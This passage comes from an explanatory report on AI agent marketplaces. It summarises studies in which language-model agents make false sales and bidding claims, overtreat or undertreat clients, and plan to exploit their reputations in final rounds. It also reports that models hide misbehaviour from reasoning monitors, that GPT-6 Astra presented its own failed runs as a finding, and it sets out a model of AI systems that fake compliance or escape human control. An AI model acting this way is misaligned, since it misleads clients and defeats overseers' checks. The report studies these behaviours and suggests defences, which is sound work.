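$$100 - 443 - 30q > 100 - 160 - 450q$$

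which requires $q$ to be above 0.67. At these prices, clients would have to catch two-thirds of all errors before careful work paid. The figure depends entirely on the invented prices, but it shows that occasional checking may not be enough when care is expensive. Pilgrim and colleagues did not run a market with both charges.

Their two markets also differ in two rules: one fines agents but doesn't charge for tokens, while the other charges for tokens but has no fines. They used a single model and adjusted some settings in a pilot. The experiment therefore shows that selection can do this to a population of agents, but not how often it would.

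### Winning customers with false claims

A developer can train a model directly on what an audience prefers instead of waiting for weak agents to go bankrupt. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers with different biographies, who each chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write what the majority had chosen. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

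El and Zou compared each trained model with its untrained version on new items. GPT-4o checked the messages against the source material. These are the results for the second method:

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
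| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One product description didn't mention what a watch case was made of, but the trained model advertised "soft and flexible silicone". A reader who sees only the pitch has no reason to rate it lower for this claim.

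The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. More than 95% of the posts still passed. Llama's posts became more accurate while also winning more readers, so gaining readers doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Qwen's sales pitches contained more false claims but won hardly any extra customers.

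The results also depend on how the audience is simulated. When El and Zou described the simulated readers by age, sex, education and income instead of by biography, misleading sales claims and populist campaign language still increased. Disinformation in campaign messages did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

They also tested the sales pitches on people, which few experiments of this kind do. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), people said the trained Llama model's pitch would make them more likely to buy. The figure with simulated readers was 55.9%, so the gain in appeal carried over to people. But like the simulated readers, they had no product to check the claims against and couldn't catch a false one.

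*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead let agents change their own instructions. Agents built on six models bid for 50 invented contracts. Each bidder had a private profile listing its true abilities, costs and delivery times, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. A second copy of GPT-4o, which could read the profiles, counted the false statements. After bidding, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions.

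The agents made false claims in most sessions even before revising. After the revision they won more contracts, and a larger share of what they said was false, even when nobody had suggested deception. The profiles fixed their abilities, so they must have won more by presenting themselves differently. Agents told to revise towards honesty could also win more often, but their methods generally worked less well on new contracts than those of agents told to deceive.

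The agents in Ying and colleagues' experiment revised their instructions only once. That isn't enough to show that deception is "evolutionarily stable", as they call it, because a stable strategy has to hold out against rivals over many generations. The client also never received any work and kept no record of who had lied, so bidders faced no penalty for false claims. The experiment therefore resembles a user hiring an unknown agent for the first time, and it doesn't show what happens when the user comes back with a second job.

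### Does a reputation keep agents honest?

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, did let clients come back. They modelled their market on car repair and medicine, where the expert knows what the client needs but the client doesn't. Each client is equally likely to have a small or a big problem. A small treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes only small problems, while a big one costs 6 and fixes both. A client whose problem is fixed gains 10 minus the price.

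An expert can cheat by giving the small treatment for a big problem (undertreatment), giving the big treatment for a small problem (overtreatment), or charging for the big treatment after giving the small one (overcharging). In each market, GPT-5.1 played four experts and four clients for 16 rounds, and each condition had 15 markets. In half of the conditions, clients could recognise experts they had used before, so experts could form a private reputation with them. Erlei and Meub also told some experts to maximise their own payoff, some to care only about fairness, and some to maximise the combined payoff of expert and client.

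Among experts who were maximising the combined payoff, reputation reduced undertreatment by about 7 percentage points and overcharging by about 12, but raised overtreatment by about 11. Among experts told to care about fairness, it raised overtreatment by about 22 points and had no clear effect on undertreatment or overcharging.

A likely reason is that clients notice when their problem remains unsolved, but can't tell when a cheaper treatment would have been enough. The big treatment is therefore the safer choice for an expert that wants to keep its clients. This explanation is an inference, with some support from a version in which clients could see which treatment they had received. In that version, the fairness-minded experts overtreated most when they had no reputation to protect.

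Reputation didn't stop experts instructed to maximise their own payoff from undertreating almost every client with a big problem, and clients kept coming as long as prices were low. The four clients together earned 55 over the 16 rounds with reputation and 160 without it. They could have earned 102 by staying out of the market. When experts had no stated goal, reputation helped clients, who earned 184 with it and 103 without it. A reputation system can't keep experts honest if clients choose mainly by price, and in this market the experts' instructions affected their honesty far more than reputation did.

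In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers in a market with public ratings. Sellers knew the quality of their goods, while buyers learned it only after paying and then gave a thumbs up or down. A seller earned 6 for selling a poor product as a good one and 4 for honestly selling a good one. Only about 46 of 357 sales (13%) were deceptive, far fewer than one would expect from the payoffs of a single sale.

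Lei and colleagues probed the sellers' intentions and found that every seller planned to exploit its reputation in the final rounds, when bad ratings could no longer hurt it. This fits the model by Gatta and colleagues, in which an agent gains by cheating once it has little future business to lose. Requiring a deposit to back each guarantee reduced deceptive sales to 14 of 462 (3%).

These figures come from five runs per condition and vary widely. In tests where sellers could also exchange messages, including some about financial trouble, they made only 7 to 10 deceptive sales under ratings alone. One would expect money worries to increase cheating, so the amount of deception seems to depend heavily on details of the set-up.

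### When the cost falls on other users

Users can also pick an assistant that serves them well at other people's expense. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users whose assistants played games in which each player gains by taking more but everyone loses if all do. Three models wrote the assistants' strategies under instructions to act either selfishly or for the group. After each set of games, users compared payoffs with a randomly chosen peer and sometimes switched to that peer's model and attitude.

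In the public goods game, the program doubles every contribution and divides it equally. In the collective risk game, the group avoids a disaster if at least half of its members contribute. In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows unless they take too much. Willis and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each game and group size:

| Game | Selfish assistants, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Selfish assistants, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
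|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 65% | 89% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 82% | 57% | 91% | 23% |
| Common resource | 44% | 91% | 81% | 15% |

Welfare is scored from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best. In groups of 64, selfish assistants took over in all three games, and the groups lost most of what they could have earned.

The users were not especially ruthless. With payoffs $\pi$ on a scale from 0 to 1, user $i$ copied user $j$ with probability

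$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pi_j-\pi_i)}}$$

so a user copied a peer who was ahead by 0.1 about 52% of the time, and one who was behind by 0.1 about 48% of the time. This slight preference was enough to transform the population over 2,000 generations. The outcome does depend on how strong the preference is, although large groups carried the greater risk of bad results in all the variants that Willis and colleagues tried.

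Part of the effect of group size comes from the rules. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.50 of it in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so players in the larger group are much more tempted to contribute nothing. Small groups also differ more from one another by chance. A few will consist entirely of cooperative assistants and do very well, and other users then copy them.

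In this game, switching to a selfish assistant benefited the user who switched, whereas a mutual fund client who chases returns mostly bears the cost personally. The players were anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not identify a selfish assistant and refuse to deal with it. The result is therefore most relevant to shared resources with many unidentified users, such as a website that thousands of agents load at the same time.

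### How work concentrates

AI agents can take on more work without getting worse, unlike the funds in Berk and Green's model, so a small lead in reputation could bring an agent most of the market. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, tested this in a simulated marketplace where agents bid for jobs or skip a round to train. After a job of quality $y$, between 0 and 1, the marketplace updates its counts of good evidence $r$ and bad evidence $s$:

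$$r \leftarrow \lambda r + y, \qquad s \leftarrow \lambda s + (1-y)$$

and the agent's public reputation for that type of job becomes

$$R = \frac{r + Wa}{r + s + W}$$

Here $a$ is the usual quality for that type of job, $W$ is the weight given to $a$, and $\lambda$ is the share of old evidence that survives each update. This is shrinkage with extra weight on recent work. Suppose $W$ is 1, $\lambda$ is 0.85 and $a$ is 0.5. A newcomer starts at 0.50 and moves to 0.75 after one perfect job or 0.25 after one total failure. An agent with a long perfect record is at 0.93, and a single failure lowers this to 0.80.

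With these settings, old evidence fades so fast that an agent's record never holds more than about seven jobs' worth of evidence, even if the agent has done thousands. The reputation updates quickly when an agent changes, but it can't distinguish between agents of similar competence, because that takes hundreds of tasks.

The marketplace scores each bid by $R^{0.6}x^{-0.4}$, where $R$ is the agent's reputation and $x$ is the bid as a share of the client's budget, and adds some random variation. Before that variation, an agent with a reputation of 0.6 must bid 54% of the budget to match an agent with a reputation of 0.9 that bids the full budget.

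Chiu and colleagues first filled the marketplace with 100 simple programs that acted at random. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get equal amounts and close to 1 when one agent gets everything. The coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types. Reputation is separate for each type of job, so a leader in one has no advantage in the others. Inequality was also greater when agents could do more jobs at once. Since these programs had no strategy, the rules of the marketplace must have produced most of the inequality.

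In a second experiment, eight language models and two fixed strategies competed for 100 rounds. The most successful model, GPT-OSS-120B, won 15% of the market, where an equal share would have been 10%. Each agent could take at most three of the 16 jobs in a round, so no model could have come near a monopoly. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded largely by bidding low; its winning bids averaged 55% of the client's budget. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average reputation but won only 10.9% of the market.

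Agents can also win more work without doing it better. Chiu and colleagues ran agents on the same model, GPT-5, and told some of them to think about their own abilities, their rivals and their long-term plans. Agents told only to reason step by step won 9.7% of the market, while these agents won 14.3%. Yet their average reputation was slightly lower, at 2.83 out of 5 compared with 2.97, so a client would have been wrong to take their larger market share as a sign of better work.

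An earlier experiment had people play under nearly the same rules as Erlei and Meub's market. Each expert with any clients served an average of about 1.5 of the four clients when people played, and between 2.5 and 4 when GPT-5.1 did. But Erlei and Meub's AI clients all ran on one model, and would tend to choose the same expert for that reason alone. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) makes the same point about language models that choose freight carriers. These models start from the same assumptions, so they agree from the first choice without copying each other.

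The simulated markets became concentrated, as predicted, although low prices and identical clients contributed to this as well as reputation. The prediction would apply most directly to real markets if many users let the same assistant choose agents for them. In the freight market, newcomers got a chance because carriers turned down some work. A popular AI agent that can run more copies of itself has less reason to turn work away, which would leave less for newcomers.

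### Paying a flat fee or paying for quality

Chiu and colleagues also varied how clients pay. With a flat fee, an agent receives its bid whatever the quality of the work, and good work benefits it only later, through a better reputation. With performance-linked pay, the marketplace multiplies the bid by the quality score, so a $100 job done at a quality of 0.6 earns $60. Training costs an agent one round of income and raises its skill by a tenth of the distance to a perfect score of 1, for example from 0.50 to 0.55.

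In the main experiment, agents trained more over time when pay depended on performance, and clients were better off. Clients also did better in every variation of the rules that Chiu and colleagues tried, with average utility rising from 0.31 to 0.66. The effect on training was weaker and depended on how long reputations lasted and how noisy they were. When the winning bids were revealed, agents undercut each other, winning bids fell from 71% to 61% of the budget, and agents spent less time training.

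A fund company is paid much like the agents with flat fees, since it too gains from good results mainly by attracting new clients. In this simulation, the prospect of future work gave agents a weaker reason to improve than direct payment for quality did. But the simulated marketplace could measure quality perfectly, and users who can't judge an agent's work would have trouble writing a contract that pays for quality.

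### Gambling has not had a proper test

The fund research suggests that a variable agent can beat a more competent one if users notice only the best results. An experiment could test this by comparing agents that use a steady method with agents that use a more variable one that is worse on average. Some users would choose the agent with the best single result, others would leave after a failure, and the experimenter would see which method spread. None of the experiments did this. The reputation score in Chiu and colleagues' marketplace is an average, so one brilliant job raises it only slightly.

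*MemeEconomy* (2026) ran a tournament in which language models competed for points, and divided each model's average gain per round by the standard deviation of its gains, much like a Sharpe ratio. Two of the top three models scored 2.27 and 2.44 on this measure, while the bottom two, which relied most on harmful content, scored 0.35 and 0.27. Models with more variable results tended to have lower totals, so this tournament did not reward risk-taking. But it ranked models by total points, and the prediction concerns markets where an exceptional result counts for more than a steady total.

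*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) offers ambiguous evidence for the prediction. When different models competed in the same game, the most aggressive one, GPT-5.4, won 31% of the time, while the more cautious Gemini and Qwen models won 8% and 12%. However, GPT-5.4's average winnings were much smaller than when it played against copies of itself, which suggests that it won through many small gains rather than a few large ones. It may also have been the better player. A fair test would compare a cautious and an aggressive version of the same model.

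The best evidence that scoring rules can make AI models take chances comes from tests that don't penalise wrong answers. We don't know whether users' choices between agents also lead the agents to take chances.

### Agents that copy and agents that are copies

The prediction that agents will play safe by conforming is also untested, because none of the experiments gave clients a way to treat an agent that failed alone differently from one that failed along with others. Researchers have studied the simpler question of whether language models follow the crowd when they can see what others chose.

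The answers conflict. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) tested 13 models and compared them with people in a well-known experiment on music downloads. When the models could see how often others had recommended each item, their choices moved away from their independent judgement about nine times as far as people's did. When the items were also listed in order of popularity, the models' choices moved about four times as far as people's. Models that reason before answering followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 was close to the human level in the ordered version.

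However, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which the agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. It also cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) suggests that some of the reported herding comes from how researchers ask their questions. Telling a model how many others chose each answer closely resembles a classic psychology experiment, which leading models recognise. When the models instead had to work out the others' opinions from a discussion, they herded much less, and in some versions not at all.

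Agents can also become alike without following each other. In eight of the ten runs where Pilgrim and colleagues charged for tokens, all 20 agents in the final round descended from a single founder. Across the ten runs, the most successful founder's descendants made up 93% of the population on average, compared with 47% in the market with fines and 32% in the neutral version. The agents never saw each other's answers, so they became alike only because the program kept copying the winners.

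This has a different cause from closet indexing but poses some of the same risk to clients. If every agent a firm can hire derives from the same prompt, hiring a second one to check the first adds little protection. Copying also happens outside simulations. Many ERC-8004 listings, for example, have identical descriptions.

### From simulations to real markets

All of these markets are artificial, and most of their clients are language models. This matters a great deal in Erlei and Meub's experiment, where the model clients looked mainly at prices and kept returning to experts who cheated them, while people playing the same game divided their business among more experts. The gain in appeal that El and Zou measured is better supported, because human readers responded much as the simulated ones had.

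Instructions also drove many of the results. Erlei and Meub told some of their experts to care only about their own payoff, and Willis and colleagues explicitly asked for selfish strategies. These experiments show which behaviour survives once it exists, but not how often developers or users would ask for it. Pilgrim and colleagues' result is more general in this respect, because neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts was told to cut corners.

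The simulated markets also replace agents far more often than real ones do. Pilgrim and colleagues' token market replaced two of its 20 agents in a typical round, whereas many real users rarely switch. The simulations therefore don't predict how quickly real markets would change. If users reconsidered their assistant once a month, the 2,000 generations in Willis and colleagues' simulations would take 167 years. Willis and colleagues say they were looking for where such a population would settle, not how quickly.

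The tasks are simple too, which could make the results either too pessimistic or too optimistic. A real company that sold an agent with 10% accuracy at arithmetic would lose its customers within days, because arithmetic is easy to check. But mistakes in a legal summary or a market forecast can go unnoticed for much longer. The experiment's token charge is also plausible, since providers pay for every token their agents produce. A firm should therefore worry more about work it never looks at than about results it checks every day, especially where doing that work properly costs the provider money.

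## How can users evaluate agents better?

The easiest ways to choose better take only some arithmetic and a few questions. Tests take more work, because someone has to prepare tasks and grade the results. Dividing work among several agents also has a drawback, since some of it goes to agents that may be worse.

### Reading a record before paying

Shrinkage corrects for luck in short records. Users can apply it without the formula by adding imaginary tasks to each agent's record, with successes at the group's average rate. If agents succeed on 75% of tasks on average, and their true success rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the right number of imaginary tasks is about 30. An agent with 10 successes in 10 tasks then gets an estimate of 81% (32.5 out of 40), and one with 92 successes in 100 gets 88% (114.5 out of 130). The second agent is the better choice despite its lower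 raw score. A developer can inflate an agent's estimate by giving it a thousand trivial jobs, so users should compare records only within one kind of task.

Users can guard against selective publication by asking how many versions of the agent the developer tested. A developer who tested 20 versions on 50 tasks could expect the best to score about 88%, even if each version's true success rate was 77%. The developer may not have kept count or may not answer truthfully, but users don't need to know the number if the published agent is tested again on new tasks.

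Before paying for a specialised agent, a user can give a cheap general-purpose model the same jobs, with the same files and instructions. This can expose the equivalent of closet indexing, in which a fund charges for active management but closely tracks an index. The case for this check rests on the evidence from funds. Only jobs where one succeeds and the other fails help to show which is better. If the paid agent alone succeeds on 4 of 30 jobs and the cheap model alone succeeds on 1, the paid agent is ahead by 3 jobs, or 10 points. But if the two were equally good and differed on five jobs, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the paid agent 19% of the time. A provider could spend extra computing on trial users, so it makes sense to repeat the comparison a few months after subscribing.

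### Giving rivals the same tasks

A general benchmark score is a poor substitute for a test on the user's own work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two models and four others real tasks from Epoch's work. The answers were graded by hand against the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. None of the six models met the full standard on any task.

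Epoch had run an earlier round in October. It consisted of 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research planning, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Each model had its own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee, and got one attempt per task without help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised all the work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader who checked only whether the report contained a clear finding would have missed the mistake.

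Hand grading is slow, so such tests are small. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. Fable 5.2 would probably still be the better model for Epoch's work, but its true lead could be anywhere from 2 to 32 points.

Which model leads also depends on the kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but calls it bad at software engineering. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports a similar split in the previous generation. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software. A firm that mostly needs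 programs written would have chosen the wrong model if it had relied on the overall index.

A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the agents is good enough. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, addresses this by having people compare each agent's work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects and Opus 4.8 on 8.3%. Fable 5 succeeded nearly twice as often, but a client who gave it a whole project would still usually have received worse work than a professional's.

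Even tests like this one use tidier tasks than most jobs involve. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three such benchmarks and found that their tasks were well defined and relatively self-contained. A user's own test should therefore include some jobs with missing files or unclear instructions. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* recommends choosing tasks that people do regularly and repeating the test as AI improves.

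### Keeping some tasks secret

Secret tasks protect against developers who train an agent for the test. Singh and colleagues showed, using Arena data, how well such training can work. A firm's past jobs make good secret tasks if they have never appeared online.

Users can also hold some tasks back from the first round of testing, then try the leading agent on them to get a fairer estimate of its competence. But a task stays secret only until the user sends it to a provider, which may keep a copy. Changing the names and figures in used tasks helps a little, and replacing the tasks helps more. This is less of a problem for a small firm than for a public leaderboard, because few developers would train an agent for one small customer.

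### Having experts inspect finished work

Inspection after hiring is the main defence against a provider that quietly cuts effort. The client should choose which jobs to inspect at random and give no warning. Suppose skipping a check saves the provider $2 per job, and losing the client would cost it $400. If inspectors always notice the missing check, inspecting more than one job in 200 makes skipping it unprofitable. If they notice it only one time in ten, the client must inspect more than one job in 20.

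Experts can be inconsistent too. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight reports from an AI safety competition, seven of them in one evening. Schipper had written down the criteria beforehand, but a script that compared the grades showed that the standard had slipped by three quarters of a level. An expert who compares agents can at least shuffle the results, hide the agents' names, and grade the first few results again at the end.

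AI models can judge far more work than people can, but many of them make the same mistakes. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, two AI judges agreed with each other on 96.3% of the answers both judged. They agreed with the majority of three human graders only 90.8% and 91.5% of the time. Agreement between AI judges therefore overstates how reliable they are. In Hong's study, the models also preferred their own output to better human work.

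An invented example shows why more AI judgements can't solve this. A judge approves 90% of good work by two agents. It also approves 30% of the first agent's bad work and 50% of the second's, because the second agent writes more persuasively. If $\theta$ is the share of an agent's work that is good, $a$ the approval rate for good work and $b$ the rate for bad work, the judge approves

$$a\theta + b(1-\theta)$$

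of the total. The first agent does good work 80% of the time and the second 70%, but the judge approves 78% of the work of both. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves the general point that no number of such judgements can guarantee that a user will identify the best system.

A small number of human checks can correct the error. Suppose the judge approves 78% of 1,000 jobs, and an expert checks a random sample of 100 from the full 1,000. If the expert approves 71 of those 100 and the judge approved 79, the judge's approval rate was 8 points too high in the sample. The corrected estimate for all 1,000 jobs is therefore 70%.

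*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a more refined version of this method, with people checking 5% to 15% of the items. Bad judges made the estimate less precise, but the method stayed valid when the judges were biased, when their errors were strongly correlated, and when all of them failed on the same 8% of items.

The jobs the expert checks need to be chosen at random, because a correction based only on jobs where the judge seemed unsure applies only to those jobs. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* concentrates human checks where they could change the decision, but it adjusts for how likely each job was to be checked.

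*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human reviews are needed, based on how well AI ratings predict them. For an agent with an 80% success rate and a judge that disagrees with the expert on 9% of jobs, about 56 expert reviews combined with many AI ratings are as informative as 100 expert reviews alone. The firm still has to pay an expert for the remaining reviews.

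### Checking how the agent worked

The best way to find the risk of rare disasters is to look at how an agent does its work. A client would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing a disaster that happens once in 1,000 tasks, but can see from the log of a single task that an agent skipped a backup check.

Users who read an agent's records need to know which steps to look for. When Zeng and colleagues asked a language model to read full records of attempts and pick the better skill, it did no better than chance. Checking the records against a short list of necessary steps, such as testing a backup or opening every source that a report cites, should work better than judging them by general impression, though nobody has compared the two in a market for agents.

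The agent can also take the required steps for show, for instance by running a test and ignoring the result. Its own explanation is even easier to fake. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. It is safer to check the command log, which the agent should not be able to edit.

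Clients then have to decide how much weight to give good conduct against finishing the task. Brennan and colleagues compare three ways for an agent to settle conflicts between the two. In their example, an assistant can complete its task by sending a document or follow a rule by withholding it. People sometimes reward sending it and sometimes reward withholding it, depending on the situation. Copies of the agent that took the rewarded action multiply, and the others disappear.

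A "task-only" agent always sends the document. It does best in a test that rewards only finished tasks, but all its copies disappear the first time people reward withholding. A second kind of agent adds up the value of the task and the importance of the rule, using fixed weights, and usually takes the action with the higher total. A third kind learns from experience. If a situation has come up $n$ times and people rewarded finishing the task in $k$ of them, this agent finishes the task with probability

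$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

so after 3 rewards in 10 cases it would send the document 33% of the time.

Brennan and colleagues simulated 144 situations, including 60 in which people never reward finishing the task. The task-only agents died out after 1.6 generations on average. A population with the best fixed weights fell about 7% further behind the ideal each generation (a loss of 0.074 in log growth). The learning agents overtook the fixed weights after meeting each situation about nine times, and after 20,000 generations their loss was about 0.5% per generation (0.005 in log growth).

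When rules have fixed weights, a valuable enough task outweighs any of them. The model is about how agents decide, but a client's scoring system can have the same fault. If a firm gives one point for every $100 a task is worth and deducts 20 points for leaking a confidential file, an agent raises its score by leaking the file to complete any task worth more than $2,000. Some violations should therefore disqualify an agent whatever else it achieves. Brennan and colleagues add that an absolute ban does harm if the rule is mistaken, so a client should keep such bans for cases where the right conduct is clear.

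The result also gives a reason to include test tasks that agents should refuse. A client who tests only for finished work will favour agents that finish it even when they shouldn't. In the model, every copy that takes the wrong action disappears, so selection is stronger than in most markets. A learning agent's behaviour also depends on its reviewers, because it will learn to break a rule if they reward it for doing so.

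### Rewarding accurate confidence

An agent that knows when it may be wrong saves its user a lot of checking. To measure this, the user can ask the agent how likely each result is to be correct, and later give it a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

$$(p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the result was correct and 0 if it was not. A lower score is better. If the true chance of success is $q$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest when the agent states $p = q$. Overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse, so this method, like a penalty for wrong guesses, removes the reward for bluffing.

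Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of tasks. The first gives every task an 80% chance of success. The second gives three quarters of the tasks a 95% chance and the rest a 35% chance, and it succeeds at those rates. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.16 and 0.09. A user who checked only the second agent's 35% group would catch 81% of its failures. Checking a quarter of the first agent's results would catch only a quarter of its failures on average.

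An agent could get a perfect confidence score by failing every task on purpose and saying that it would fail. It could also improve its score by accepting only easy tasks. Users should therefore compare agents' confidence scores on the same tasks and use them alongside success rates.

### Dividing the work

A user who moves all work to the agent currently ahead can get stuck with one that was only lucky early on. In 1933 William Thompson proposed giving each option a share of the trials equal to the chance that it is the best. If one agent has succeeded on nine of ten tasks and another on seven, a user with no other information would give the first agent 84% of the work and the second 16%. As results come in, the better agent's share grows. If the user already knows that agents of this kind differ little, the split should start closer to half and half.

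Shifting work to an agent gradually also limits the damage if the agent behaves well to win trust and then exploits it. But such an agent could wait until its share of the work is large, so the client should also limit what a single job can put at risk, for example by restricting the agent's access to money or files.

Newcomers need some work to build a record, much as the exploring firm in Aridor and colleagues' simulations needed some users who chose at random. Reserving a tenth of the work for newcomers often loses few successes. If newcomers succeed on 75% of jobs and the current agent on 85%, the reserve loses one success per 100 jobs. If it turns up an agent that succeeds on 90%, moving the other 90 jobs to that agent gains 4.5 successes per 100 jobs from then on. On a platform where new identities are easy to create, a developer could claim the reserve repeatedly under new names, so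 the platform should limit it to one agent per verified developer.

Dropping an agent after one failure discards many good agents and gives the rest a reason to avoid risks. A running score lets the user tolerate some failures. To tell an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks from one that succeeds on 80%, the user starts the score at 1, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success and halves it after each failure. If the user drops an agent when its score falls to one eighth, a 90% agent has at most a one-in-eight chance of ever being dropped, while an 80% agent lasts about 50 tasks on average.

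This rule can be too lenient toward an agent with a long good record. An agent with 90 successes in 100 tasks could fail the next eight and still keep the job, so recent results need extra weight. A single failure is enough to drop an agent if it reveals a dangerous habit, such as deleting files without a backup. Clients should also count a failure just as heavily when other agents failed too, unless the failures show that the task was impossible. Otherwise, agents have a reason to use the same methods as everyone else.

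### What a platform can do without knowing the truth

A marketplace usually can't inspect every job and often learns of bad work only through complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty for this case in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. They simulated markets where AI agents wrote product listings from real catalogues and could invent attractive features, such as "fully waterproof". Even when the agents were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false.

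If the platform lowers a seller's reputation in proportion to complaints, honest sellers lose reputation too, because some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. For example, suppose 5% of buyers complain by mistake, the penalty equals the complaint rate, and a seller recovers a quarter of its lost reputation each round. An honest seller's reputation then settles at 0.8, or four stars out of five.

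Yang and colleagues' penalty, called CARP, ignores complaints up to a threshold. With $D$ for the complaint rate and $r$ for the seller's reputation, from 0 to 1, the seller loses

$$c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\ D-\tau)$$

where $c$ sets the general severity and $\tau$ is the threshold. The platform can estimate the usual rate of mistaken complaints from its least-criticised sellers and set $\tau$ somewhat above it. In the experiments, the mistaken rate was 5% and the threshold 7.5%.

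The factor $1+\lambda r$ increases the penalty for sellers with a high reputation, because buyers check their claims less closely and the same lie leads to fewer complaints. Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to about 3.6, which assumes that a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect reputation. A platform can't learn this figure from complaints, so it would need to guess it or check some claims itself.

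Honest sellers kept all their sales under the CARP penalty, compared with 89% to 96% under five other penalties. Buyers and honest sellers together did best under CARP with all four models tested. In these comparisons, every dishonest seller also had a mechanism called SPARC. After the seller's rating fell, SPARC gave it a short reminder to reconsider its recent changes, without mentioning honesty.

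The penalty alone barely changed how often agents lied, and a neutral reminder given at the same times as SPARC's also had little effect. With the penalty and a version of SPARC that kept the reminder in memory, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the others. A platform can impose CARP, but the agent's developer would have to install SPARC. Even without SPARC, the penalty moves sales away from agents that draw complaints, so honest agents could spread even if no individual agent changed.

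A clever seller could lie just enough to stay below the threshold. If misled buyers complain with probability $p_d$, satisfied ones with probability $p_f$, and the threshold is $(1+m)p_f$, the share of false claims that goes unpunished is

$$\frac{m\,p_f}{p_d-p_f}$$

With the threshold at 7.5% and $p_d$ at 30%, this is 10%. The models were bad at exploiting the threshold. When Yang and colleagues told them to do it, 47% to 77% of the models' claims were false, and their reputations collapsed.

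Under the formula, every claim a seller makes could be false without any penalty if misled buyers complain only 7.5% of the time. For much of what AI agents do, complaints are nearly that rare because users don't notice the faults. Yang and colleagues didn't test sellers who work together, and a seller could presumably harm a rival with false complaints.

### Why a penalty can be too strong

Harsher penalties, which a platform might try if weak ones don't deter cheating, can backfire. Lo and Zhao (2026) show how in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In their model, people judge AI systems and reduce the growth of those they consider selfish by a fraction $\pi$. They misjudge a system with probability $\epsilon$. In a marketplace, growth could mean the number of jobs or copies.

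There are four kinds of system. Selfish ones ignore the rules, and compliant ones follow them at a cost $c$. Others pay a cost $c_D$ to look compliant without being so, or a cost $c_E$ to escape human control altogether. The last two never receive a penalty. Relative to a system with no costs or penalties, the four grow by

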